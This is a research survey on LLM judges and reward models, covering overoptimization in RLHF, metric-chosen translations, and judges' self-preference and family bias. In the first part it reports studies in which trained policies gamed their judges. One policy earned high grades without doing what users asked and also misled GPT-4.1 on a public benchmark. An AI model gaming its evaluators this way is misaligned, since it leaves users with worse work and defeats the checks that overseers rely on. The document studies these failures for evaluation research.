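Reward models' accuracy on a benchmark predicted well how good they were at choosing between drafts. In one experiment, 113 reward models each chose among 16 drafts by Tulu 3 8B, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, on seven sets of tasks. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87.

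A reward model's benchmark score was a poor guide to how well it worked in training. Researchers used 17 of the reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. The reward models that scored worst on the benchmark also produced poor results in training. But as long as the reward model suited the model being trained, benchmark scores anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 led to about equally good results.

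Some reward models with top benchmark scores barely improved the policy. These had started from a different model than the policy, such as Llama 3.1 Instruct. Even that model is closely related to the policy's starting model, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct come from the same Llama base model and differ only in their later training. Results also suffered when the reward model was trained on a different set of prompts than the policy.

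Malik and colleagues don't establish why a shared starting model matters so much. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a high-scoring reward model and apply it to their own model, rather than download the reward model itself. The benchmark's ranking remains useful for choosing among finished drafts.

An earlier comparison was more discouraging. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models, those that scored higher on the original RewardBench tended to produce worse results in training.

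### A judge that was better earlier

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied using LLM judges to train models for creative writing. They first trained a 32-billion-parameter gold judge on pairs of Reddit stories, treating the story with more votes as the better one. It agreed with the votes on 79% of new pairs. They then trained smaller judges, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's verdicts.

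Half of the smaller judges gave only a verdict, and the other half wrote out their reasoning first. During training, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and the policy learned to favour stories like it. All the models came from the Qwen3 family.

The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on fixed pairs of stories at every size, but they usually did worse when used to train a policy. In seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the verdict-only judge reached a higher peak rating from the gold judge. The average difference was 126 Elo points, and five of the eight differences were clearly larger than the noise.

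(Elo is a rating scale, also used in chess, on which a lead of 100 points means winning about 64% of comparisons.)

In one run, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained by a reasoning judge of the same size peaked at 803 gold Elo and then fell to 501. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the earlier version's story about 85% of the time. By the last step, a policy whose judge was the same model without any judge training had reached 542, so someone who looked only at those final scores would have concluded that training the judge was useless.

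The larger policy began to decline sooner. With a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. More capable policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, though the experiment doesn't show that this caused the earlier decline.

Raychev and colleagues also saved one reasoning judge at several points in its own training and used each version to train a policy. The version with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later one with 82.3%. The extra three points came from pairs of human stories and apparently didn't carry over to the policy's stories. This was a single series of runs, so it shows that a more accurate judge can produce a worse policy, but not how often that happens.

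The gold judge's assessments may not match a reader's. In one of the better runs, 94% of the policy's stories opened with the same line. When a different, larger Qwen judge compared the best stories from the two kinds of training, it chose the story from verdict-only training in only 42 of 80 cases.

### When other judges are misled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, ran a similar experiment on general chat requests and got an apparently opposite result. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. They trained Qwen3 models to predict its scores from 0 to 9, again with and without written reasoning, then used these trained judges to train three small language models.

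Policies trained by the judges without reasoning overoptimized in the usual way. Most eventually earned close to the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their scores from the gold judge fell. Larger judges only delayed this. For policies trained by the reasoning judges, the gold judge's scores kept rising until the end of training.

Fixed tests hadn't predicted the difference. On ordinary responses, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning agreed with the gold judge slightly more than the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge (87.8 versus 85.9, where 100 is perfect agreement).

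However, when Liu and colleagues read more than 100 outputs from the most successful policy, they found that it had learned to win high grades without doing what users asked. It did this consistently, so the gold judge's high scores were wrong. Rewriting the judge's instructions to guard against such outputs didn't solve the problem.

The policy built from Llama 3.1 8B misled other judges too. On Arena-Hard, a public chat benchmark, GPT-4.1 compares each answer with a baseline model's. The policy scored 89.6% on creative writing, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. GPT-4.1 had played no part in the training, and the benchmark's requests and grading format differed from those used in training. The other two small models didn't score as high on the benchmark, so the effect depends on the policy as well as the judge.

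This result weakens the gold-judge design. A falling gold score is good evidence that something has gone wrong, but a rising one may mean only that the gold judge shares the training judge's weakness. Checking the scores with a second LLM judge may not help either. In this case, people had to read the outputs to find the problem.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Liu and colleagues' successful reasoning judges had first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning. When Liu and colleagues skipped that step and trained reasoning judges only by rewarding correct verdicts, as Raychev and colleagues had, the policies trained against those judges overoptimized like the rest.

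In both studies, the policies that the gold judge rated highest were trained with the judges whose way of reaching a verdict was most like its own. Raychev and colleagues' gold judge gave verdicts without reasoning, while the one in Liu and colleagues' study reasoned first. Some of the apparent advantage of each kind of judge may therefore come from sharing the gold judge's errors.

### Translations chosen to please a metric

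Translation offers better evidence because people have rated the outputs. Many translation systems generate several candidates and use a learned metric to choose one. If the metric needs a reference translation, the system can score each candidate against the others instead and choose the one with the highest average score, which is called minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding. If the metric needs only the source text, the system chooses the candidate with the highest score.

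In *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024) had Gemini 1.0 Pro write 128 candidate translations of each source text, then used various metrics to choose among them. The table compares scores for the model's ordinary translations with scores for those chosen by MetricX-QE, a metric that needs no reference translation. The scores are averaged over 14 language pairs.

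| Scored by | Ordinary translation | Chosen with MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| COMET-22 | 85.2 | 84.4 |
| chrF, a formula | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The system's MetricX-QE score improved greatly, as expected, since it was trained to raise that score. Its scores also improved greatly on MetricX, a closely related metric, and on two metrics from another family. Only the last two rows of the table suggest a problem.

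Human raters then marked errors in translations of 400 passages for each of six language pairs. They found the translations chosen with MetricX-QE worse than the ordinary ones. Choosing translations with a single metric generally brought no improvement over ordinary translation, and in four cases the result was significantly worse. So the common precaution of evaluating with a metric that wasn't used to choose the translations would have given the wrong answer in several cases.

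In one Chinese text, a seller says that an item hasn't been shipped yet and can go out in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both chose a translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Both metrics scored this smooth translation above the ordinary one, but the human rater marked a serious error in it. In most of the language pairs, choosing translations with one metric made them less accurate, even where it made them more fluent.

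Earlier studies found that people preferred translations chosen this way. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that those gains came mostly from fluency, and that modern language models are already so fluent that the metric's errors now outweigh any gains.

Choosing translations by their average rank across several metrics worked better. People rated the best such combination significantly above ordinary translation. Combining the metrics partly corrected for their individual mistakes, since an error that one metric misses may lower another's score. But only one person rated each translation, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

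*Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with LLM judges. When Prometheus 2, an open LLM judge, chose among Chinese-to-English translations, the average score it gave rose from 3.54 to 4.06, while the average COMET-22 score fell from 81.6 to 80.8.

A metric can also influence a system less directly, by being used to choose its training data instead of its final translations. In tests of this, each metric still tended to favour models trained on data it had chosen. But most of the other metrics, including formulas such as chrF, also scored these models higher than one trained on randomly chosen data, so much of the improvement was probably real.

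The paper by Pombal and colleagues, who work at Unbabel, also helps explain why the company's Tower system was ranked higher by metrics than by human evaluators in the 2024 translation contest. They report that Tower used COMET to choose its translations. The organizers ranked systems with two other metrics, MetricX and CometKiwi, but these are similar enough to COMET to share some of its errors.

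To correct such scores, Pombal and colleagues trained a model to predict COMET's score from those of several other metrics, using translations chosen without COMET. They then replaced COMET's scores for the suspect system with the predictions. Among the best systems, this raised agreement with the human ranking only from 0.678 to 0.685.

The 2025 contest's automatic ranking had the same problem, as Kocmi and colleagues had warned it might. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) reports that Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the automatic ranking for all but one language pair, but human raters placed it considerably below the top systems. It was still a good system, and the best among those that met the contest's limits on size and training data.

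The automatic ranking also helped determine which systems people rated, with a target of 18 systems per language pair. An overrated system can therefore take the place of a better one, and the human ratings can't correct that because they don't include the better system.

### Fresh labels and what they cost

The usual remedy is to collect new labels on the current policy's outputs and retrain the judge on them. Leike and colleagues proposed training the reward model and the policy at the same time, with a person giving feedback throughout. Each round of labels then trains the judge on outputs from the system it is about to score.

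Fresh labels are most useful on the outputs that the judge scores highest. In the best-of-N example, someone who checked 100 random drafts would have about a 10% chance of finding the trick, whereas about ten of 100 best-of-100 winners would contain it. Training the judge on the new labels would then lower its score for outputs that use the trick.

Collecting human ratings for a new system mainly takes raters' time. In the 2025 translation contest, raters spent an average of 96 seconds on each English-to-Chinese passage and 23 seconds on each English-to-Ukrainian one. With nearly 400 ratings per system, adding one system took about 10.6 hours for Chinese and 2.5 hours for Ukrainian.

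Training needs far more labels than a contest does. Raychev and colleagues' policies wrote stories for 192 prompts at each of about 460 steps, or some 88,000 pairs. Labeling them all at 90 seconds each would take one person about 2,200 hours, more than a year of full-time work, for a single training run. Developers can label a sample instead, but the policy keeps changing, so the labels start to go out of date as soon as training resumes.

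Raters who take more time don't always produce reliable labels. Kocmi and colleagues found that neither the raters' speed nor the number of errors they marked predicted how well they agreed with one another. The correlation between raters was 0.96 for Egyptian Arabic but 0.23 for Chinese.

A judge retrained on one system's outputs may also be useful only for that system. Kovacs and colleagues considered training a metric on human ratings of translations that another metric had chosen. They warned that this would be expensive and that the new metric might not work on translations from a different model or translations chosen with a different metric.

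## Do LLM judges prefer their own outputs, and is that preference wrong?

An LLM judge sometimes compares another system's answers with its own, for example when a developer tests a new model against the older one that does the judging. If the judge favours its own answers, a tendency researchers call self-preference, every new system starts at a disadvantage. Self-preference is hard to measure because the judge's own answer may be the better one.

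### When picking its own answer is right

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and picks its own 70 times. If its answers really are better on 70 of the questions, an unbiased judge would also pick them 70 times. The preference is wrong only when the rival's answer is better:

| | The judge's own answer is better | The rival's answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| Judge picks its own answer | Justified self-preference | Harmful self-preference |
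| Judge picks the rival's answer | Missed merit | Correct verdict |

A perfect judge would have 70 questions in the top left cell and 30 in the bottom right. But a judge would also pick its own answer 70 times if it chose that answer in 58 of the 70 cases where it is better and 12 of the 30 where it is worse. The total looks unbiased, although the judge wrongly rejects the rival's answer in 40% of the cases where the rival's is better.

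In general, if a is the share of questions on which the judge's own answer is better, j the rate at which it picks its own better answers, and h the rate at which it picks its own worse ones, then

share of own picks − a = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − j)

The first term on the right is undeserved credit and the second is missed merit. In the example both are 0.12, so they cancel.

Even a high h doesn't prove favouritism. A judge that guesses because it can't tell which answer is better will pick the worse one half the time, whether or not it wrote that answer.

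### Early evidence and self-recognition

Zheng and colleagues, who introduced the chat benchmark MT-Bench in 2023, were among the first to report that LLM judges tend to favour their own answers. They called this tendency self-enhancement bias.

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, asked whether judges favour their own text because they recognize it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarize 1,000 news articles from each of the XSUM and CNN/DailyMail datasets. They then showed each model one of its own summaries next to one by a person or another model. In one test it had to pick the better summary, and in another the one it had written.

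GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, compared with 50% for random guessing. Llama 2 couldn't distinguish its summaries from those of the two GPT models.

The researchers had no quality ratings, but they found indirect evidence of bias. If, for example, GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time, the two rates add up to 130%. Unbiased judges' rates would add up to 100%, so at least one of the two must favor its own summaries too often. The totals in the experiment also exceeded 100%.

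However, the verdicts were noisy. When the order of the summaries was swapped, GPT-4 reversed its choice in 25% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 58% and Llama 2 in 89%. The researchers averaged the results from both orders to reduce this effect.

To test whether recognition causes the preference, Panickssery and colleagues used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries, which raised their accuracy above 90%. The better a model became at recognizing its summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was nearly linear. It also held when they trained a model on one news dataset and tested it on the other.

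They then tried to rule out other explanations:

- The training might have improved the models' summaries, which would justify a stronger preference. But the judges slightly preferred the summaries from before the training.
- Any training on pairs of summaries might have had the same effect. The researchers therefore trained other copies to pick the longer summary, the one with more vowels or the more readable one. These copies fell on the same line, with recognition and preference still rising or falling together.
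- In a separate test without training, they labeled each summary with its source and sometimes swapped the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 preferred whichever summary carried their own name. On CNN/DailyMail the labels made no clear difference, and nor did they for Llama 2.

The second result could also count against the causal claim. Training on any comparison task may make a model's answers more decisive and less dependent on order, which could push both scores away from 50%. Training also did not consistently strengthen the link within single pairs. On XSUM, the correlation between recognizing a summary and preferring it rose from 0.41 to 0.74 for GPT-3.5 but fell from 0.73 to 0.58 for Llama 2.

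Panickssery and colleagues themselves call their results initial evidence, and they acknowledge that they didn't control for the true quality of the summaries.

### Tasks with an answer key

On math, code and multiple-choice questions, an answer key can show whether a judge's preference was justified. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges with 3 to 72 billion parameters from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families. Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven other models, which ranged from Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The questions came from MATH500 (competition math), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many subjects) and MBPP+ (short Python programs).

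Models that solved more problems also picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three datasets. Most of this self-preference was justified. When Qwen2.5 72B picked its own answer from a math pair with one right and one wrong answer, that answer was correct 96.6% of the time.

Yet when Qwen2.5 72B was wrong and the rival model was right, Qwen chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Stronger models generally showed this harmful self-preference more often than weaker ones on both datasets.

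The two results are compatible because a strong model's own answer is rarely the wrong one. Suppose the judge's own answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and the judge picks it in 950 of them. In the other 40 pairs the rival's answer is correct, but the judge still picks its own in 34. Then 97% of the judge's votes for itself are justified, even though it rejects the rival's answer in 85% of the pairs where the rival is right.

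A new system that is better than the judge would be right in many more of the pairs. If it were right in 600 of the 1,000 and the judge still got 85% of those wrong, it would wrongly lose 510 comparisons. Testing against weaker models would reveal little of this problem.

### Stand-in judgments for open-ended tasks

Open-ended requests have no answer key. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used the majority vote of three other models instead: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. They call these votes gold judgments. Their measure, the DBG score, is

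DBG = share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer − share in which the gold judges pick it

They tested Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models on 500 examples each from AlpacaEval (general requests), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and German-to-English translation.

By the gold judges' standard, Qwen2.5 72B slightly underrated its own answers when comparing them with Llama 3.1 70B's. Qwen preferred its own answers in 52.3% of pairs, while the gold judges preferred Qwen's in 54.5%. Llama, judging the same pairs, preferred Qwen's in 50.0%, so without the subtraction, Qwen would appear to show mild self-preference.

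The gold judgments are imperfect. On 100 pairs that people also judged, the gold and human judgments agreed 74% of the time. The overall win rates were closer, at 66% and 63%, because many of the disagreements cancelled out.

Larger models had lower DBG scores. Against Llama 3.1 70B, the score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5 0.5B but only 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B. This seems to contradict the finding that stronger models have more harmful self-preference, but the two studies measure different things, as two invented judges show:

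| | Weak judge that guesses | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 10% of pairs | 90% of pairs |
| Picks its own answer when better | 50% | 98% |
| Picks its own answer when worse | 50% | 80% |
| DBG score | +40 points | +6 points |

The strong judge has a higher rate of harmful self-preference but a much lower DBG score, because its own answer is rarely worse. The weak judge guesses, so it picks its own answer half the time even though that answer is usually worse. This gives it a very high DBG score without it favouring itself.

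### A control group for hard questions

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) uses a control group to separate favouritism from poor judging.

1. Find a question on which the judge's own answer is worse than a reference model's answer.
2. Have the judge compare the two answers in both orders, and record the average probability it gives to its own.
3. Find another model whose answer to the same question is also worse than the reference answer.
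4. Put that answer in place of the judge's own and repeat the comparison.
5. Subtract the second probability from the first, and average the differences over all such questions.

If a judge scores its own wrong answers at 60% and other models' wrong answers at 55%, only the 5-point excess counts as self-preference. The judge makes the rest of the error regardless of which model wrote the answer.

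Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to four earlier studies, including the three described above, with 16 models and nine datasets. They report that evaluator uncertainty accounts for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference.

That average matches the plain mean of the percentage reductions for 50 combinations of judge and dataset, excluding the news summaries. Some reductions are larger than 100%, because the judge favoured other models' worse answers over its own, and these offset cases where a large bias remained. On MATH500 the average reduction was 99%, but Qwen2.5 72B still had an excess of 20 points, measured on 20 questions. Across all datasets, 28 of the 54 results in the paper's main table still showed a statistically significant excess.

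The table below shows the Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval, with Llama 3.1 70B as the reference. The figures are average probabilities, in percent.

| Judge | Given to its own worse answer | Given to another model's worse answer | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | 50.0 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | 49.1 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | 43.7 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 35.8 | 32.5 | +3.3 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 15.7 | +9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 10.4 | +11.9 |

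The smallest model, with a DBG score of 41.7, was guessing. Larger judges made fewer errors of both kinds, but errors in favour of other models fell faster. On MMLU the excess also grew with size, from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5 3B to 19.3 for Qwen2.5 72B. But there the probability that the judges assigned to their own wrong answers also rose, from 53.9% to 62.0%. Llama 3.3 70B had the largest excess on MMLU, at 23.3 points.

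In these families, the larger models do seem to favour their own errors more. On AlpacaEval, though, part of the trend may come from differences in how far the answers fell short of the reference. The control requires both answers to lose to the reference, but not by the same margin, so a 32B model's losing answers may be nearly as good as the reference while a smaller model's may be plainly bad. This is less of a problem on MMLU, where answers are right or wrong.

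Unequal margins could also explain why self-preference reversed on the news summaries from the 2024 study, with an excess of −18 to −23 points for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The substitute summaries for GPT-4 came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B. GPT-4 may have given them more votes because they were better than its own, even though they had also lost to the reference. The reversal weakens the 2024 evidence for self-preference, but it doesn't show that GPT-4 is biased against itself.

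"Uncertainty" also probably doesn't describe everything the control removes. On MMLU questions that Llama 3.2 1B answered correctly and Qwen2.5 32B didn't, Qwen gave 99.9% to its own wrong answers and about 91% to other models' wrong answers. The judge is confident in these cases, and it probably favours any answer that agrees with its own mistake.

Whether this should count as self-preference depends on what the judge is used for. If it ranks systems, the excess matters most, because it gives the judge's own model an advantage over others that make the same mistakes. If it has to recognize a new system's correct answers, the full error rate matters, because the new system loses the comparison whether the judge favours its own text or rates a wrong answer as correct.

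### Does reasoning help?

Chen, Wei and colleagues found that harmful self-preference fell when judges reasoned step by step before their verdict, and fell further with reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. But better judging alone would lower the rate of harmful self-preference, so the result doesn't show that reasoning reduces favouritism.

Roytburg and colleagues repeated the step-by-step test with their control group. The table shows the excess in points, without and then with reasoning.

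| Judge | MATH500 | MMLU | MBPP+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 → −7.3 | 0.3 → −12.2 | 1.0 → 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 → 4.4 | 23.3 → 9.7 | 9.0 → 4.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 9.4 → 18.9 | 10.3 → −4.8 | 6.6 → 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | −2.8 → 18.4 | 12.9 → 10.3 | 6.9 → 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 12.4 → 8.3 | 17.1 → 10.3 | 0.5 → 2.3 |

Reasoning probably helps somewhat, but not reliably. The paper concludes that the evidence it helps is limited, and describes a rise in self-preference on MMLU. The raw rates did rise there for four of the five judges, but the excess fell for all five. Across the three datasets, the excess fell in 11 of 15 cases. The two largest increases, for the smaller Qwen models on math, start from figures based on fewer than 30 questions. However, the tests with reasoning used many more examples than those without, so the two sets of results aren't strictly comparable.

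On open-ended requests, Chen, Wang and colleagues found no clear advantage for reasoning models. The DBG score was 2.6 points for Qwen2.5 32B, 4.8 for a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1 and 0.6 for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model built on the same base. With 500 requests, differences this small could be due to chance. QwQ-32B's score also had little room to rise, since the gold judges already preferred its answers in 92.4% of pairs.

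### Newer models

Most of these judges date from 2024. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) tested 12 newer ones, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each judge decided whether a single output met a specific requirement, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. A program could check the verdicts on two of the benchmarks, IFEval (following instructions) and LiveCodeBench (programming).

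Their main measure is a ratio:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge wrongly passes / share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-5's ratio was 20, compared with 1.8 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.8 for Qwen3 235B. A judge that wrongly passed 1% of other models' failures and 20% of its own would have a ratio of 20, so GPT-5 did not necessarily pass most of its own failures. Of all GPT-5's verdicts, 97% were correct. On IFEval, its ratio was 1.5, with a margin of error that includes 1.

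GPT-5's failures may just be harder to spot than other models'. To check, Pombal, Rei and Martins grouped the programs by how often all 12 judges assessed them correctly. GPT-5's ratio was still about 14 in the two hardest groups and 7 in the next, so difficulty explains only part of its ratio. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the ratio was 6.0 overall but only 1.1 and 2.0 in the two hardest groups.

Even among equally hard programs, a judge could fail to spot errors in its own programs for a reason unrelated to authorship. If it misread the problem when writing the program, it may misread it again when checking.

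On IFEval, raising Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort from the default to high increased its accuracy from 84% to 92%, but also increased its ratio from 1.0 to 1.6. A higher ratio isn't necessarily worse for other systems. For example, if wrong passes fall from 10% to 3% for the judge's own outputs and from 10% to 2% for everyone else's, the ratio still rises from 1 to 1.5.

The study also offers some support for the self-recognition hypothesis. For nine open-weight judges, the combined ratio on LiveCodeBench was 1.88 for outputs that the judge identified as its own and 0.72 for its other outputs. This correlation does not establish causation, because easily recognized outputs may differ in other ways.

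On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with requirements written by people, GPT-5 gave itself a relative bonus of more than 4 points out of 100, measured against a panel of five judges. A bonus that large could change the ranking of closely matched systems. But the two Claude judges and the two Llama judges were no more lenient towards their own failures than towards those of other models, and were mostly stricter. Self-preference therefore has to be measured for each judge and task.

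Earlier research with human ratings also found that judges differ. *Play Favorites* (2025) used expert ratings of more than 5,000 outputs to adjust for quality and found that some judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, still scored their own outputs too high.

### When the judge is told who wrote the answer

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. To remove differences in writing style, they had each model pick 20 items from a list of 200 prewritten story ingredients, such as events, settings and characters. Each model did this 30 times. All ten models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one.

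Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher, on average, than the others' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated its selections highly. The average self-preference was 0.003 points after adjusting for each judge's strictness and each model's average quality, and excluding two judges that gave almost everything the same scores.

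Opposite biases in individual judges can average out to near zero, and the judges varied considerably. The design also removes any effect that depends on wording, so it can't rule out self-preference in ordinary text.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues showed judges the same selections with a label that read either "your own selection" or "another language model". Scores were 0.43 points higher under the "own" label than under the "other" label, and it made no difference whether the label was true. All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for work labeled as its own, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for work labeled as another model's.

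The effect was smaller for full-length research proposals. The "own" label raised the overall score by 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but slightly lowered the score for feasibility.

Some other tests of 2026 models found little favouritism. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 favoured transcripts labeled as Claude's by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The older Haiku 4.5 showed clearer favouritism. *The Quiet Bundling*, a newsletter article about coding agents, reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 didn't rate their own company's code more favourably.

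A developer can avoid the effect of labels by leaving authorship out of the prompt. This is harder when a model revises its own drafts, because the conversation shows which text it wrote.

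## Do judges favour related models and familiar-looking text?

An LLM judge can put a new developer's system at a disadvantage even when the judge's own answers aren't in the comparison. The judge may favour models from its own family, models trained on its outputs, or any text that resembles what it would have written. In the best-controlled test so far, a model gained three to eight percentage points when the judge came from the same family, with a matching loss for its rivals.

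### Familiar text

Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a particular language model:

perplexity = exp(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability that the model gave each token based on the preceding text. Suppose the three tokens of a short reply had probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their geometric mean is 0.25, so the perplexity is 4, the same as if each token had been one of four equally likely options. A less expected wording, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.02 and 0.1, has a perplexity of 10. A model's own writing usually has low perplexity for that model, because the model mostly picks tokens to which it gives high probability.

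Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, suggest that this explains self-preference. They used Chatbot Arena, a collection of 33,000 pairs of chat responses with human votes. For each pair, they computed how much more predictable the first response was to the judge than the second. They then grouped the pairs by this difference and compared how often the judge and the human voters chose the first response in each group.

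Four of the six judges in the main test, including two versions of Vicuna, favoured low-perplexity responses more strongly than people did. So did several Llama models in a follow-up test. For most judges, the pattern was about the same whether or not the judge had written one of the responses, which suggests that a judge favours its own text no more than other equally familiar text.

This correlation could have other causes. Longer answers often have lower perplexity per token, because the earlier words make the later ones easier to predict. A judge that favours long answers more than people do would therefore show the same pattern. One of the four judges, a Pythia model, also fits the explanation badly. It favoured low-perplexity text and assigned lower perplexity to its own responses than to other models' responses, yet it slightly underrated its own.

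Wataoka and colleagues also couldn't test this account on GPT-4, which had the strongest self-preference of the eight models, because they couldn't obtain its perplexity values. GPT-4 chose its own response in 94.5% of cases where people preferred that response, but chose the rival's in only 42.5% of cases where people preferred the rival's.

Pombal and colleagues tested whether familiarity could explain self-preference in nine newer open-weight judges doing rubric-based grading. They sorted outputs into four groups by perplexity, which is lower for more familiar text. In the lowest-perplexity group, judges still wrongly passed failed programs 1.48 times as often when they had written the programs themselves as when an unrelated model had. On medical conversations the ratio was only 1.03. The judges' own outputs may still have been the most familiar ones within that group, so the test doesn't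 rule out an effect of perplexity.

### Relatives of the judge

To measure family preference, researchers have to separate it from the judge's general strictness and from real differences in quality. *Play Favorites* does this with a regression:

judge's score = strictness + β × human score + self-bias + family-bias + adjustment for the criterion + error

The self-bias term applies only when the judge grades its own answer, and the family-bias term only when it grades an answer from another model in its family. β measures how closely the judge follows the human ratings. In a simulated example with β at 0.8, self-bias at 0.25 and no other terms, an answer that people rate at 0.5 gets 0.4 if another model wrote it and 0.65 if the judge did.

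The data came from nine models' answers to 596 prompts, each rated by three trained people on criteria such as completeness and faithfulness to the source. GPT and Claude judges scored models from their own families higher than the human ratings justified. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, overrated both of the older Claude models. Llama and Mistral judges showed no family preference, and Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down, especially for faithfulness.

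Noise in the human ratings could produce part of this pattern. If the ratings don't reflect some real differences in quality, those differences may show up as bias in the regression. Strong families would then appear to favour their own outputs, and weak models to underrate theirs. Agreement between the three raters averaged only 0.28 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, although all three gave the same score 81% of the time. The results were similar when scores from judges outside the family replaced the human ratings, which makes noise a less likely explanation.

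*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) compares different judges on the same answers, so it doesn't need a perfect measure of quality. One judge from each of four model families compared answers from every pair of families on 194 prompts, in both orders, for 9,312 verdicts. No judge saw its own answers.

The table shows the share of comparisons that each family won. If a judge changed its verdict when the order changed, each side got half a win.

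| Family being judged | Wins with its own family's judge | Wins with the other three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

A more obvious measure of bias, the gap between a judge's support for its own family and its support for the other three, mostly reflects answer quality. The panel as a whole rated Qwen's answers highest and Yi's lowest. By this measure, the Qwen judge has a bias of 16 points and the Yi judge has none, even though the Yi judge was generous in rating Yi's weak answers as highly as the other families' answers on average.

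The average difference was 6.7 points. It didn't shrink when Awuni and colleagues adjusted for the blind verdicts of two human annotators, though the annotators agreed with each other on only two thirds of the pairs.

The judges were unreliable, reversing their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed (78.8% for the Gemma judge). A reversed pair counts as a tie, which hides any family preference. Among pairs with consistent verdicts, the difference was 21 points, but those pairs are not a random sample, and the four judges contributed unequal numbers of them.

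Awuni and colleagues also tested whether familiarity could explain family preference. Text from the judge's own family had an average log probability per token of −0.69, compared with −1.38 for other text (perplexities of about 2 and 4). Adding this measure to a regression that already adjusted for quality and length reduced the family effect by 61%.

Judges' preference for related models is therefore largely associated with how familiar the text is, but familiarity may not cause the preference. Models related to the judge have similar training, which could make their text both easier for the judge to predict and closer to what it rates highly. A stronger test would be to reword answers so that they are more or less predictable but equally good.

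The preference also varies with the task. On programming problems, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 was 12 times as likely to wrongly pass a failed program from its relative gpt-oss-120b as one from an unrelated model. The ratio was 1.6 to 1.7 for two Claude judges and 1.2 for two Llama judges. Difficulty probably explains part of GPT-5's ratio, as with its own programs. On medical conversations, the Claude and Llama judges were stricter with their relatives than with other models.

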